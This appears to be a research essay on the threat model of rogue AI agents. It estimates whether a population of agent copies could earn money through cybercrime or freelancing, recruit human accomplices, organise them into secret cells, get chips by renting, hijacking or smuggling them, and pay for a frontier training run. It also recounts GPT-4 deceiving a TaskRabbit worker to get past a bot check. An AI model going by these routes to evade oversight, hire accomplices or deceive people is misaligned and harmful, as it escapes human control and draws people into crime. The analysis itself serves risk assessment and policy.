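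Nobody has a reliable worldwide total for cybercrime. In a forum comment, LucaRighetti estimated it at roughly $30 billion to $300 billion a year by comparing several imperfect sources. One method multiplies the FBI's figure by four, because the United States is about a quarter of the world economy, then doubles the result to account for unreported crimes. For 2024, this gives about $133 billion. LucaRighetti distrusts the estimates in the trillions that companies often quote, some of which have no published method. One estimate of $1.5 trillion includes $800 billion from illegal online markets, much of which people might not normally call cybercrime.

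One per cent of LucaRighetti's range would be $300 million to $3 billion a year, which seems like enough to pay for a large training run. To take even that share, the population of agents would have to be one of the largest criminal enterprises in the world, since $300 million is more than a third of all ransomware payments in 2024.

Much of the total is also unavailable to weak agents. Victims' losses include repair costs and lost business, which don't go to criminals. Existing criminals already take the rest, and they have experience, human partners and access to the same open-weight models. A state group that can steal $1.5 billion at once has skills that weak agents lack by definition.

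Defenders also adapt. Ransomware payments fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, as police broke up major groups and more victims refused to pay. A population of agents that relied on one kind of crime could lose much of its income within a year, and its methods would be easier to recognise if the agents were identical copies.

A copy would also be unable to spend some of its money. Most cryptocurrencies keep a permanent public record of every payment, so investigators can follow stolen funds and ask exchanges to freeze them. If half of a copy's income is frozen or seized, the income it needs to break even on a rented H100 rises from $3.28 to $5.90 an hour, and if 80% is lost, it rises to $14.75. The share lost could well increase as the fund grows, because several hundred million dollars attracts far more attention than a few thousand, and anyone selling chips on that scale will want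 to know who is paying.

### What happens to income as copies multiply

The doubling times above hold only if the ten-thousandth copy earns as much as the first. That is unlikely, because copies of one model have the same strengths and would compete for the same jobs.

Human freelancers have already seen something similar. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, examined 2.26 million Upwork contracts. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Ratings, education and job history became less useful for predicting who got hired, and the hourly rate became more so. Clients in those categories moved towards cheaper workers.

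Prices have fallen even where demand is growing. According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13%, so total income in that category rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, also found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. But the growth is mostly in work that weak agents do badly. 虎嗅网 reports that nearly half of the AI-related IT projects require expert-level experience, while entry-level projects fell by 29% in the first half of 2026.

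The population would also have to undercut better agents. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put the cost of using OpenAI's model as a software engineer at under $6 an hour. Clients would have no reason to pay a weaker agent that much for the same work. Several weak agents sharing a chip might still earn more than $6 an hour between them, but their rivals keep getting cheaper. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of using large models fell by 39% in one month, while the price of renting chips rose. A population that rents chips would have paid more for them while competing with cheaper agents.

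A simple model shows how this limits growth. Suppose each copy earns $5 an hour after losses while the population is small, and every extra thousand copies lowers each copy's hourly income by 10 cents. At 20,500 copies, income falls to the $2.95 rent, leaving no surplus. The total surplus peaks at half that number, 10,250 copies, at about $92 million a year.

Copies with separate wallets would have trouble stopping there. Each could still profit by starting one more copy, although the extra competition would cost the others more than that copy gained. If they all did so, the population would keep growing until none of them had any money left to save. Even if they agreed to stop at 10,250 and pool the surplus, they would need more than two years to save $200 million, and the developers would have advanced further by then.

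## Recruiting human accomplices

Even with $200 million, a population of AI agents would still need people to run a large computing project. Software can order goods and pay invoices, but it could not sign a lease. Banks and landlords want a legal identity, and a contract needs the signature of someone a court can hold to it. Someone also has to accept deliveries and have premises to put them in. An electrician has to connect hardware that draws more power than an ordinary socket can provide, and someone has to repair broken machines.

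Andon Labs ran into these limits with its San Francisco shop, even though it had nothing to hide. Luna, the agent in charge, found painters on Yelp (Slashdot, *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*). But the company's founders signed the lease and helped with permits (SFist, 2026), and Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's two full-time workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An uncontrolled population of agents would have no company to do these things, so it would have to find other people to do them.

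How many people an agent needs depends on how it spends its money. If it only rents chips, one person with a valid identity might be enough for a while. To own thousands of chips, it needs people to buy, house, wire and repair them.

### Why people might help

Some helpers would be innocent, such as a painter or courier who does a routine job for normal pay and has no reason to ask who the client is. Others would be paid facilitators, who know or suspect something is wrong and take the money anyway. Sympathisers would help out of conviction, perhaps because they are attached to a particular AI or think AI systems should be free.

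Some of these people could reveal much more than others. A painter knows an address, while a facilitator may know about accounts, equipment and other helpers, and has a good reason to keep quiet until the police offer a lighter sentence for talking. Sympathisers may be the most loyal, but they may also boast or change their minds. People can also move between groups. For example, an electrician who finds a flat full of servers may start to wonder what they are for.

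### Agents that hire people

The idea of an AI hiring someone to get past an obstacle goes back at least to the safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the model was stuck on a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots and got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for one-off jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model made up a cover story.

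Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has let agents search for people, hire them and pay them through software. By December, it advertised more than 787,000 profiles, though there are far fewer jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 tasks about two weeks after the launch. The median pay was $25 per worker, and 99 of the tasks (32.7%) came through software channels instead of the ordinary website. One of these was a delivery to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another was a $90 job to design a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." Some of the 99 may have come from people running scripts, so the number that agents posted on their own initiative is unknown.

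Half the tasks drew 29 or more applications, but requesters hired very few applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar reported that 0.8% of places were filled, although other counts in their study imply about 2.4%. The site had changed little by the end of May, when YeckehZaare (2026) audited 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the listings. Of the 779 that advertised real tasks, 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Two rival sites were nearly empty.

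Plenty of people are willing to work for an agent, but there is little evidence that agents get much done this way. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an agent on the site usually works for the company or developer that connected it. That gives investigators someone to question, which they would not have with an uncontrolled population of agents.

Workers may not know they are working for an agent. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, the site labelled the requester "human" in 300 of 303 cases, including every task that came through a software channel. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent gains the physical abilities of anyone it hires, such as driving a car or meeting someone in person. That seems right for errands, but a $25 payment will not secure the months of continuing responsibility that a lease or a server room requires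 from someone.

Agents also have trouble checking physical work. Among the tasks YeckehZaare examined, 37% asked for photographs as proof and 31% asked workers to prove their identity. An agent that cannot visit a building has to trust the photographs or pay a second person to inspect it, who would then also know the address.

An agent could also employ people for longer. Lichtenberg reports that the agent running Andon Labs' Stockholm café advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. But employees notice when their employer behaves oddly, which would endanger an operation that depended on secrecy. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The baristas eventually put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

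### Paid help for North Korean workers

The best evidence on paid facilitators comes from North Korean IT workers, who for about eight years have used false or stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. They pay people in the United States to keep the companies' laptops running and connected in their homes, so that the workers seem to be in the country. Like AI agents, the workers can do the job online but have no usable legal identity or local address.

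Many helpers kept going for years. An Arizona woman named Chapman hosted machines from October 2020 to October 2023 and was sentenced to eight and a half years (Schneier, 2025, *First Sentencing in Scheme to Help North Koreans Infiltrate US Companies*). She charged $176,850 for her help (Fortune, 2025). A Nashville man, Knoot, hosted laptops for about 13 months and made only $15,100, according to the US Department of Justice. Another helper, Prince, ran a company that supplied workers for just over four years and personally made $89,000, according to CyberScoop.

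Two men in New Jersey managed hundreds of devices in an operation that reached over 100 companies and made more than $5 million for North Korea. The Record's *New Jersey men given lengthy sentences for running North Korean laptop farms* reports that they received sentences of nine and nearly eight years. The US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that Didenko, a Ukrainian, received five years for selling stolen American identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 companies.

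Police have not ended the scheme. American authorities raided nearly 30 of these "laptop farms" in 2025. In September 2026 they searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Prosecutors have also charged two men with hosting laptops from 2019 to 2026. The FBI told companies in October that, besides hosting machines, helpers now appear on camera, ship packages and even make threats in person.

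This help is fairly cheap. Tom's Hardware's *Two US citizens get combined 16 years in prison* reports that the New Jersey men have to forfeit $600,000 that they were paid. That is at most 12% of what the operation made. If a copy on a rented H100 already loses a tenth of its income and gives helpers another 12%, the income it needs to break even rises from $3.28 to about $3.78 an hour. Many agents that could pay their rent could also pay this extra amount.

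A population of AI agents might find it harder than North Korea does to organise human helpers. North Korea's scheme has a state behind it, experienced managers and workers skilled enough to earn programmers' salaries. Its helpers also mostly keep laptops, which fit on a shelf and use little electricity. Chip smugglers have found intermediaries for AI hardware, but humans run those networks.

### Devotion to a chatbot

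There is much less evidence that people would do this out of conviction, although some users do become deeply attached to particular chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users compared it to losing a friend, and so many people protested that the company restored access for paying subscribers within days.

Hiding servers for an AI is a much bigger step than complaining to a company, but a population of agents would need only a tiny share of a large audience to take it. If one user in 100,000 were willing to host hardware, a chatbot with ten million users could find 100 hosts. Getting that audience would be difficult. GPT-4o's users had grown attached to it over months of conversation on a popular service, while a population of weak agents would start with no users. It would also have to approach people without knowing which would help and which would call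 the police.

### How long a hundred helpers could stay hidden

Suppose each helper has a chance q of giving the operation away in any month, whether through a confession, a careless remark or a police search. If the helpers' chances are independent, n of them keep the operation hidden for m months with probability

P = (1 − q)^(n × m)

Over a year, 100 helpers add up to 1,200 helper-months. If each helper has a 1% chance of exposing the operation each month, the chance of staying hidden for the year is 0.99^1200, or about 6 in a million. At 0.1% a month, it is about 30%.

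| Monthly chance per helper | 10 helpers hidden for a year | 100 helpers hidden for a year | Helpers at which the chance is about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.0006% | 6 |
| 0.3% | 70% | 3% | 19 |
| 0.1% | 89% | 30% | 58 |

The answer depends almost entirely on q, which nobody has measured for helpers of this kind. The North Korean cases offer a rough guide. Chapman, Knoot and Prince were active for about 36, 13 and 50 months. If the authorities discovered each of them at the end of that time, there were three discoveries in 99 months, or about 3% a month. This estimate is too high because it leaves out helpers who were never caught. If, for every helper who was caught, nine others worked equally long without being discovered, the rate would be about 0.3% a month.

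Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, reached much lower rates from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and a scandal over the FBI's forensic tests. In his model, the chance of exposure after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of leaking it in a year. His estimates of p run from about 4 to 245 in a million. If a 5% risk of exposure is acceptable, then at the lowest rate about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years, and 125 could keep one for a century. At the highest rate, the five-year limit falls to about 42 people.

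Even at Grimes' highest rate, 100 helpers would have about a 98% chance of staying hidden for a year. That estimate looks far too optimistic for a population of agents. Grimes deliberately chose figures that favour the conspirators, for instance by counting all 30,000 NSA staff as people who knew about PRISM. His model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, and police look for laptop farms. His conspirators were mostly government employees with careers to protect, whereas the agents' helpers would be strangers paid over the internet. A rate between 0.1% and 1% a month seems more plausible for paid helpers, though this range is a judgement, not a measurement.

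Grimes counts only people who know the secret, so relying on unwitting workers would help a population of agents. A courier who does not know about the scheme cannot confess to it, but he can still answer questions about where he took the boxes.

### Separate cells

A population could keep one exposure from bringing down the whole operation by dividing its helpers into *cells*, small groups that know nothing about one another. Suppose 100 helpers are split into 20 cells of five, and exposing a helper destroys that helper's cell but no other. If each helper has a 1% chance of exposure each month, each cell has a 55% chance of lasting a year (0.99^60), so about 11 of the 20 should survive. The chance of losing all 20 is about one in eight million.

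Cells limit the damage when somebody gets caught, but only if they really are separate, and they don't lower the chance of anyone getting caught. The North Korean scheme suggests that this can work, since it continued after Chapman's arrest and dozens of raids. But its organisers are mostly outside the reach of American police. If an AI population keeps its agents on machines that its helpers host, a raid on the helpers takes the agents too.

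Separating the cells also makes the work harder, because each needs its own premises, bank account and suppliers, and they cannot share a good electrician. If all 20 cells communicate directly, investigators have 190 connections to trace. A central hub cuts that to 20, but anyone who finds the hub may find every cell. The agents could avoid some of this communication by following a plan fixed in advance, and police could not offer a captured agent a shorter prison sentence in exchange for information. But because the agents are copies and behave similarly, breaking up one cell would help police recognise the rest.

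Organizing human accomplices into separate cells is more useful to AI agents that only need to survive than to agents trying to train a large model. Suppose a three-month training run needs all 20 cells to keep working, and each cell has five people. If each person has a 1% chance per month of disrupting their cell's work, the run has a 5% chance of finishing undisturbed. At a monthly risk of 0.1%, that chance rises to 74%. Software that can continue training without a missing site would improve the odds of finishing but slow the run somewhat.

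The number of helpers needed also grows with the amount of hardware. If each host kept one eight-chip server at home, a month-long run on 100,000 H100s would need 12,500 hosts. Even if each host had only a 0.1% chance per month of giving themselves away, about 12 would do so during the run. A fine-tuning project on 64 chips would need only eight hosts. At the same rate, there would be a 91% chance that none of them gave themselves away in a year. At 1% a month, that chance would fall to 38%.

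## Who holds the hardware and how much a population could get

A population of agents needs chips as well as willing hosts. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of those chips had not yet been installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

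The stock is much larger now. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled during 2025, so manufacturers sold about 13 million of the 20 million that year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that quarterly sales grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that pace held through 2026, sales this year would be roughly 33 million, and the total would be a little over 50 million.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, which Google designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

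The companies that train frontier models are often tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer was using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
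| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These total about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. So most of the world's AI chips were used for something other than frontier work, such as choosing advertisements or serving smaller companies' models.

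Smaller owners also held many of the chips. The 29% that the five giants did not own comes to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million of them, according to the newsletter post *Weekly*, and SpaceXAI had roughly 0.6 million. That leaves about 4 million with smaller cloud companies and other buyers. Epoch AI notes that, by Nvidia's own disclosure, about half of its data-centre revenue comes from customers outside its four or five largest. Concentrated ownership is therefore not much of an obstacle for a population that wants a few hundred chips, but it is a serious one for a population that wants 100,000, because few owners have that many to spare.

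These counts cover data-centre chips and leave out home gaming cards, some of which can run a small model. They also compare chips by their peak speed at simple arithmetic, which is only a rough guide to usefulness. Epoch AI found that in a year the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. So a population on older H100s would fall behind competitors on newer hardware faster than the chip counts suggest.

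### What a newcomer pays

AI chips need a lot of fast memory, and memory was scarce in 2026. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and existing AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. Customers with long-term contracts buy on agreed terms, while newcomers have to compete for what is left. The shortage probably affects renters too, since cloud companies that cannot add machines quickly can charge more for the ones they have.

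Epoch AI reported in May that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026, and it suspected that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the main cause. If a copy earns $4 an hour and loses a tenth of it, a 30% rise in rent, from $2.27 to $2.95 an hour, would cut its surplus roughly in half.

Large blocks of chips may also cost more per chip than small ones. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so if it accounted for the entire price, each would cost about $5.70 an hour. The true figure is lower because the price also covers part of the successor, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. An unknown customer wanting thousands of connected chips at short notice would be unlikely to get better terms.

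### Hijacked devices

Attackers pay no rent for hacked household devices. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under common control), contained more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. Zhou and Freeman used it to estimate what an AI worm of the same size could run. In the version Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports, each copy of a 26B model needs 15 boxes, so two million boxes could hold about 133,000 copies. Together, those copies would produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as many as 40 H100s.

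The reported numbers do not fit together. When Zhou and Freeman ran the model on 15 real boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens a second, and

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second.

Each copy would have to produce 0.6 tokens a second for the total to reach 80,000. Perhaps the estimate was based on faster software than the experiment used, or it contains a mistake. If 40 H100s produce 80,000 tokens a second, each produces 2,000, and only 26 are needed to produce 52,000. The correction changes little for a population's prospects, because 26 chips would fill just over three standard eight-chip servers and 40 would fill five.

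Renting 40 H100s for a year at $2.95 an hour each costs about $1.03 million. A population with that much money could match the botnet's capacity without hijacking any televisions. Zhou and Freeman describe data-centre chips as a clear, high-value target for this kind of malware. Five hijacked servers would match the whole botnet, but their owner would lose about $2,800 a day in rent and would have a strong reason to investigate.

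Even the lower figure of 26 exaggerates what the boxes could contribute to training. It compares how fast the boxes and the H100s generate text, which uses very little of an H100's computing power when the chip is serving only a few requests. For each token, the chip has to read the relevant weights from memory, but it does hardly any arithmetic with them before reading the next ones. Its speed therefore depends on how fast it can read from memory, and most of its arithmetic units sit idle.

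We can estimate the arithmetic directly. The model in the experiment was Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for any one token. Each of those parameters takes about two operations, so a token needs about 8 × 10⁹ FLOP. The botnet would therefore perform

52,000 × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.

An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Two million TV boxes generating text would together do about a fifth of that. In a real training run, one H100 might sustain 40% of its lower 16-bit peak, which is about as much arithmetic as all the boxes would do together.

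That comparison somewhat understates how useful the boxes would be for training. During training, a machine can process many tokens each time it reads the weights, so its processor spends less time waiting than when it generates text. But training also needs more memory. Besides the weights, the machines must store the corrections they are about to make and a running record of earlier ones. A common method takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 416 GB for a 26B model. At 4 GB a box, that would fill at least 104 boxes, compared with the 15 that can run the finished model. The boxes would also have to exchange far more data over home internet connections, and some would drop out when their owners switched them off.

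Even if all these problems were solved and the boxes could train as fast as 40 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about 200 years. A botnet like this would instead help a population survive, because it would run over a hundred thousand very slow copies with no central machine to unplug.

### Rented machines

A population that had saved $200 million could rent about 7,700 H100s for a year, or 31,000 for three months, at $2.95 an hour each. That is an enormous amount of computing for a university or a start-up, but it costs less than Anthropic spends on computing in two days. Epoch AI puts the company's computing spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

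Renting 31,000 chips from a cloud company requires a negotiated contract, a credit check and probably months of waiting. Small orders get much less attention, and some providers have rented out eight-chip machines with hardly any check on the customer. But 7,700 chips would mean more than 960 such machines, and machines rented through separate small orders would lack the fast connections that ordinary training depends on.

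Some networks let people rent out their own hardware for cryptocurrency, which would suit an agent that can pay but can't pass an identity check. But Allen and colleagues found that mainstream AI has not yet really adopted decentralised infrastructure, and they call for more rigorous comparisons of its cost with that of centralised services. Networks that serious AI companies rarely use are unlikely to have tens of thousands of idle H100s.

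Governments could make renting harder by requiring identity checks. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. The department had not issued a final rule by early 2026. Export rules had mostly dealt with shipping chips, so a foreign company could often rent chips abroad that it could not import. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government apply export controls to people who use restricted chips over the internet, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

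Both measures target foreign customers, above all Chinese companies, and neither was designed to stop rogue agents. An identity check would stop an agent acting alone, as it stopped the models in RepliBench. An accomplice with a genuine American passport would pass, but the check would still link each account to a person investigators could question and limit how many accounts that person could open. Checks also work only where providers have to make them, because an agent can just as easily pay a provider in a country that doesn't require them.

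### Bought machines and the smugglers' record

One advantage of buying chips over renting them is that no cloud company can cancel the account. If an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of a server and network equipment, $200 million buys 5,000 of them, before any spending on electricity, buildings or repairs. The same $40,000 would rent one H100 for about 19 months at $2.95 an hour, so buying makes sense only if the population expects to keep its machines running longer than that.

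The closest human comparison is the smuggling of AI chips into China. The United States restricts exports of the best chips there, and buyers will pay a premium for them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024. Its middle estimate of 140,000 would be about 2% of the world's stock at the end of that year. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips from its estimates for China.

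Individual operations have been much smaller than that total. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice said it had broken up a network, partly based in Texas, that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and similar chips over about eight months. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,300 chips, close to what our imaginary population could buy. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, and a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty.

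A month earlier, in a smaller case, prosecutors had charged four people accused of sending 400 A100s, an older chip, to China through other countries. Those chips are equivalent to about 125 H100s. The authorities stopped two further shipments, which included ten computers with H100s, before they left. In a much larger case, in March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme in which a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of them for customers in China. At $40,000 each, that money would buy around 60,000 H100s. A scheme on that scale needs people inside the supply chain and customers with billions to spend, and a new population would have neither.

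The latest allegations concern Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models. The US government says Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and also rented time on foreign clouds, according to Ferreira (2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Saleem (2026, *Moonshot Owns Secret NVIDIA GB300 Servers and Tapped Thailand's GB300 Stash*) adds that some of the rented chips were in Thailand. Neither account gives the number of chips. If the allegations are true, even a company with its own engineers and plenty of money found it useful to rent some of the computing power it needed.

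Smugglers' success is an uncertain guide to how well agents would do. Smuggling is harder in one respect, because the chips have to cross a watched border. A population could have an accomplice buy chips and keep them where the sale is legal, so it would only have to hide who the real customer was. But a smuggler's work ends when the chips are delivered to a company in a country whose government has little interest in helping American prosecutors. The population would have to keep its chips running for months, and it might not find any government willing to tolerate them. The power they draw would add to the risk. Smugglers can also resell a shipment if the first buyer disappears, while a population gains nothing from its chips until somebody installs them.

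This evidence suggests that a rich and well-organised population could get a few thousand chips. Getting tens of thousands would put it among the largest known smuggling schemes. All smugglers together may have moved 140,000 chips in 2024, about 8% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Checking where chips are

In response to chip smuggling, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. It would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips, but had not become law by early 2026. Nvidia built its own location software in late 2025 but made installing it optional for customers.

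One way to check a location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the time t that this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

d = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km of the server. Signals in real networks are slower, so the chip is usually a good deal closer than the limit. The test can confirm that a chip is in, say, Malaysia and not in China, but it cannot find the building.

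It also doesn't show who is using the chip. A server that an accomplice buys and runs in Ohio would pass every test, whatever was running on it. To catch a population, the authorities would also need a register of owners, so they could ask why a company with no employees had bought 500 chips. Unless owners could add the feature with a software update, it would not cover the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold.

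## What a frontier training run costs

Whether a few thousand chips would be enough to build a frontier model depends on how much arithmetic the training takes. Developers seldom publish that number, but anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from can estimate it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, like the one on the TV boxes, N counts only those.

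### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That total includes both pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

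In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters per token and learned from some 60 tokens for each of those parameters, or 27 trillion in all. The formula then gives

6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Nesov chose these numbers partly to fit Anthropic's disclosure, so they don't confirm it, but they give an idea of what a run of nearly 10²⁶ FLOP involves.

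An H100 running at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 per H100-hour, a fairly typical price in 2025, the run costs about $140 million. At the late-November price of $2.95, it costs about $205 million. Finishing in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, less than 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts.

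| Size of run | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $20 million | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $205 million | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 690 million | $2 billion | 290,000 | 400 MW |

A population that had saved $200 million could therefore barely afford one run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If it spent the money on 5,000 chips instead, the run would take about 19 months.

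Kaplan's statement is about most of Anthropic's models, so the best ones may have used more compute. Nesov suspects that Fable, one of the company's strongest, did. He assumes it used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $615 million. He expects a larger successor to need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $3 billion at the same rental price.

### How far the price could move

Two open-weight models provide a check on the 40%, because their makers published their size, training tokens and chip-hours. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reported using 30.84 million H100-hours. That is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, or 34% of 10¹⁵. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training took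 2.66 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which again gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip.

So assuming 40% is slightly optimistic. At 34%, the 10²⁶ run costs about $240 million. Meta and DeepSeek also had experienced engineers, and a population of weak agents might manage only 20%, which would double the original 40% estimate to $410 million.

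The same two models show how cheap a strong open-weight model can be to train. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, Llama's final run would cost about $91 million and DeepSeek-V3's about $8 million. DeepSeek's own estimate was $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Both models are old by December 2026 standards, but DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best in the world when it was released.

Rental prices change a lot from month to month. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when chips for immediate rental had sold out. At $2.35, the run costs about $163 million if it uses 7,900 chips for a year. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, so the price may soon drop again. Even if it halved, the run would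 cost about $80 million.

At current rents, newer chips would not help much, and a population short of money would do better with older ones. EconoTimes reports rents of $6.88 an hour for the H200 and $9.52 for the B200. The H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic no faster. The B200 trains models a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the work an H100 does in an hour costs more than $4 on a B200.

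### What the final run leaves out

DeepSeek's report says that its $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which can cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research and development. By its estimate, most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models, not the final runs of released ones. If a population had to spend four dollars on experiments for every dollar of final training, its 10²⁶ run would cost about $1 billion in all.

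That ratio is probably too high for a newcomer copying published methods, since OpenAI was trying to find out things nobody knew. But a newcomer can't skip experiments altogether. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a predictable curve as parameters, data and computing increase, so developers can use a series of small runs to forecast a big one. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Anthropic runs experiments to reduce uncertainty before it commits computing to a big run, and the useful ones go to the people who decide on those runs.

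Small experiments can give misleading results, though. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little or do harm in small runs but become valuable in large ones. In its invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that regularly trains large models will notice this, but a population of agents that can run only small tests might discard the technique, or adopt one that works at 10²⁰ FLOP and fails at 10²⁶.

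Teams save copies of the model during training, so a broken machine usually sets them back hours rather than months. A disappointing finished model is much worse, because the whole run is wasted. If an inexperienced team has a one-in-three chance of getting a good model from each attempt, it will need three attempts on average, which would cost about $615 million, while a population with $200 million can pay for only one.

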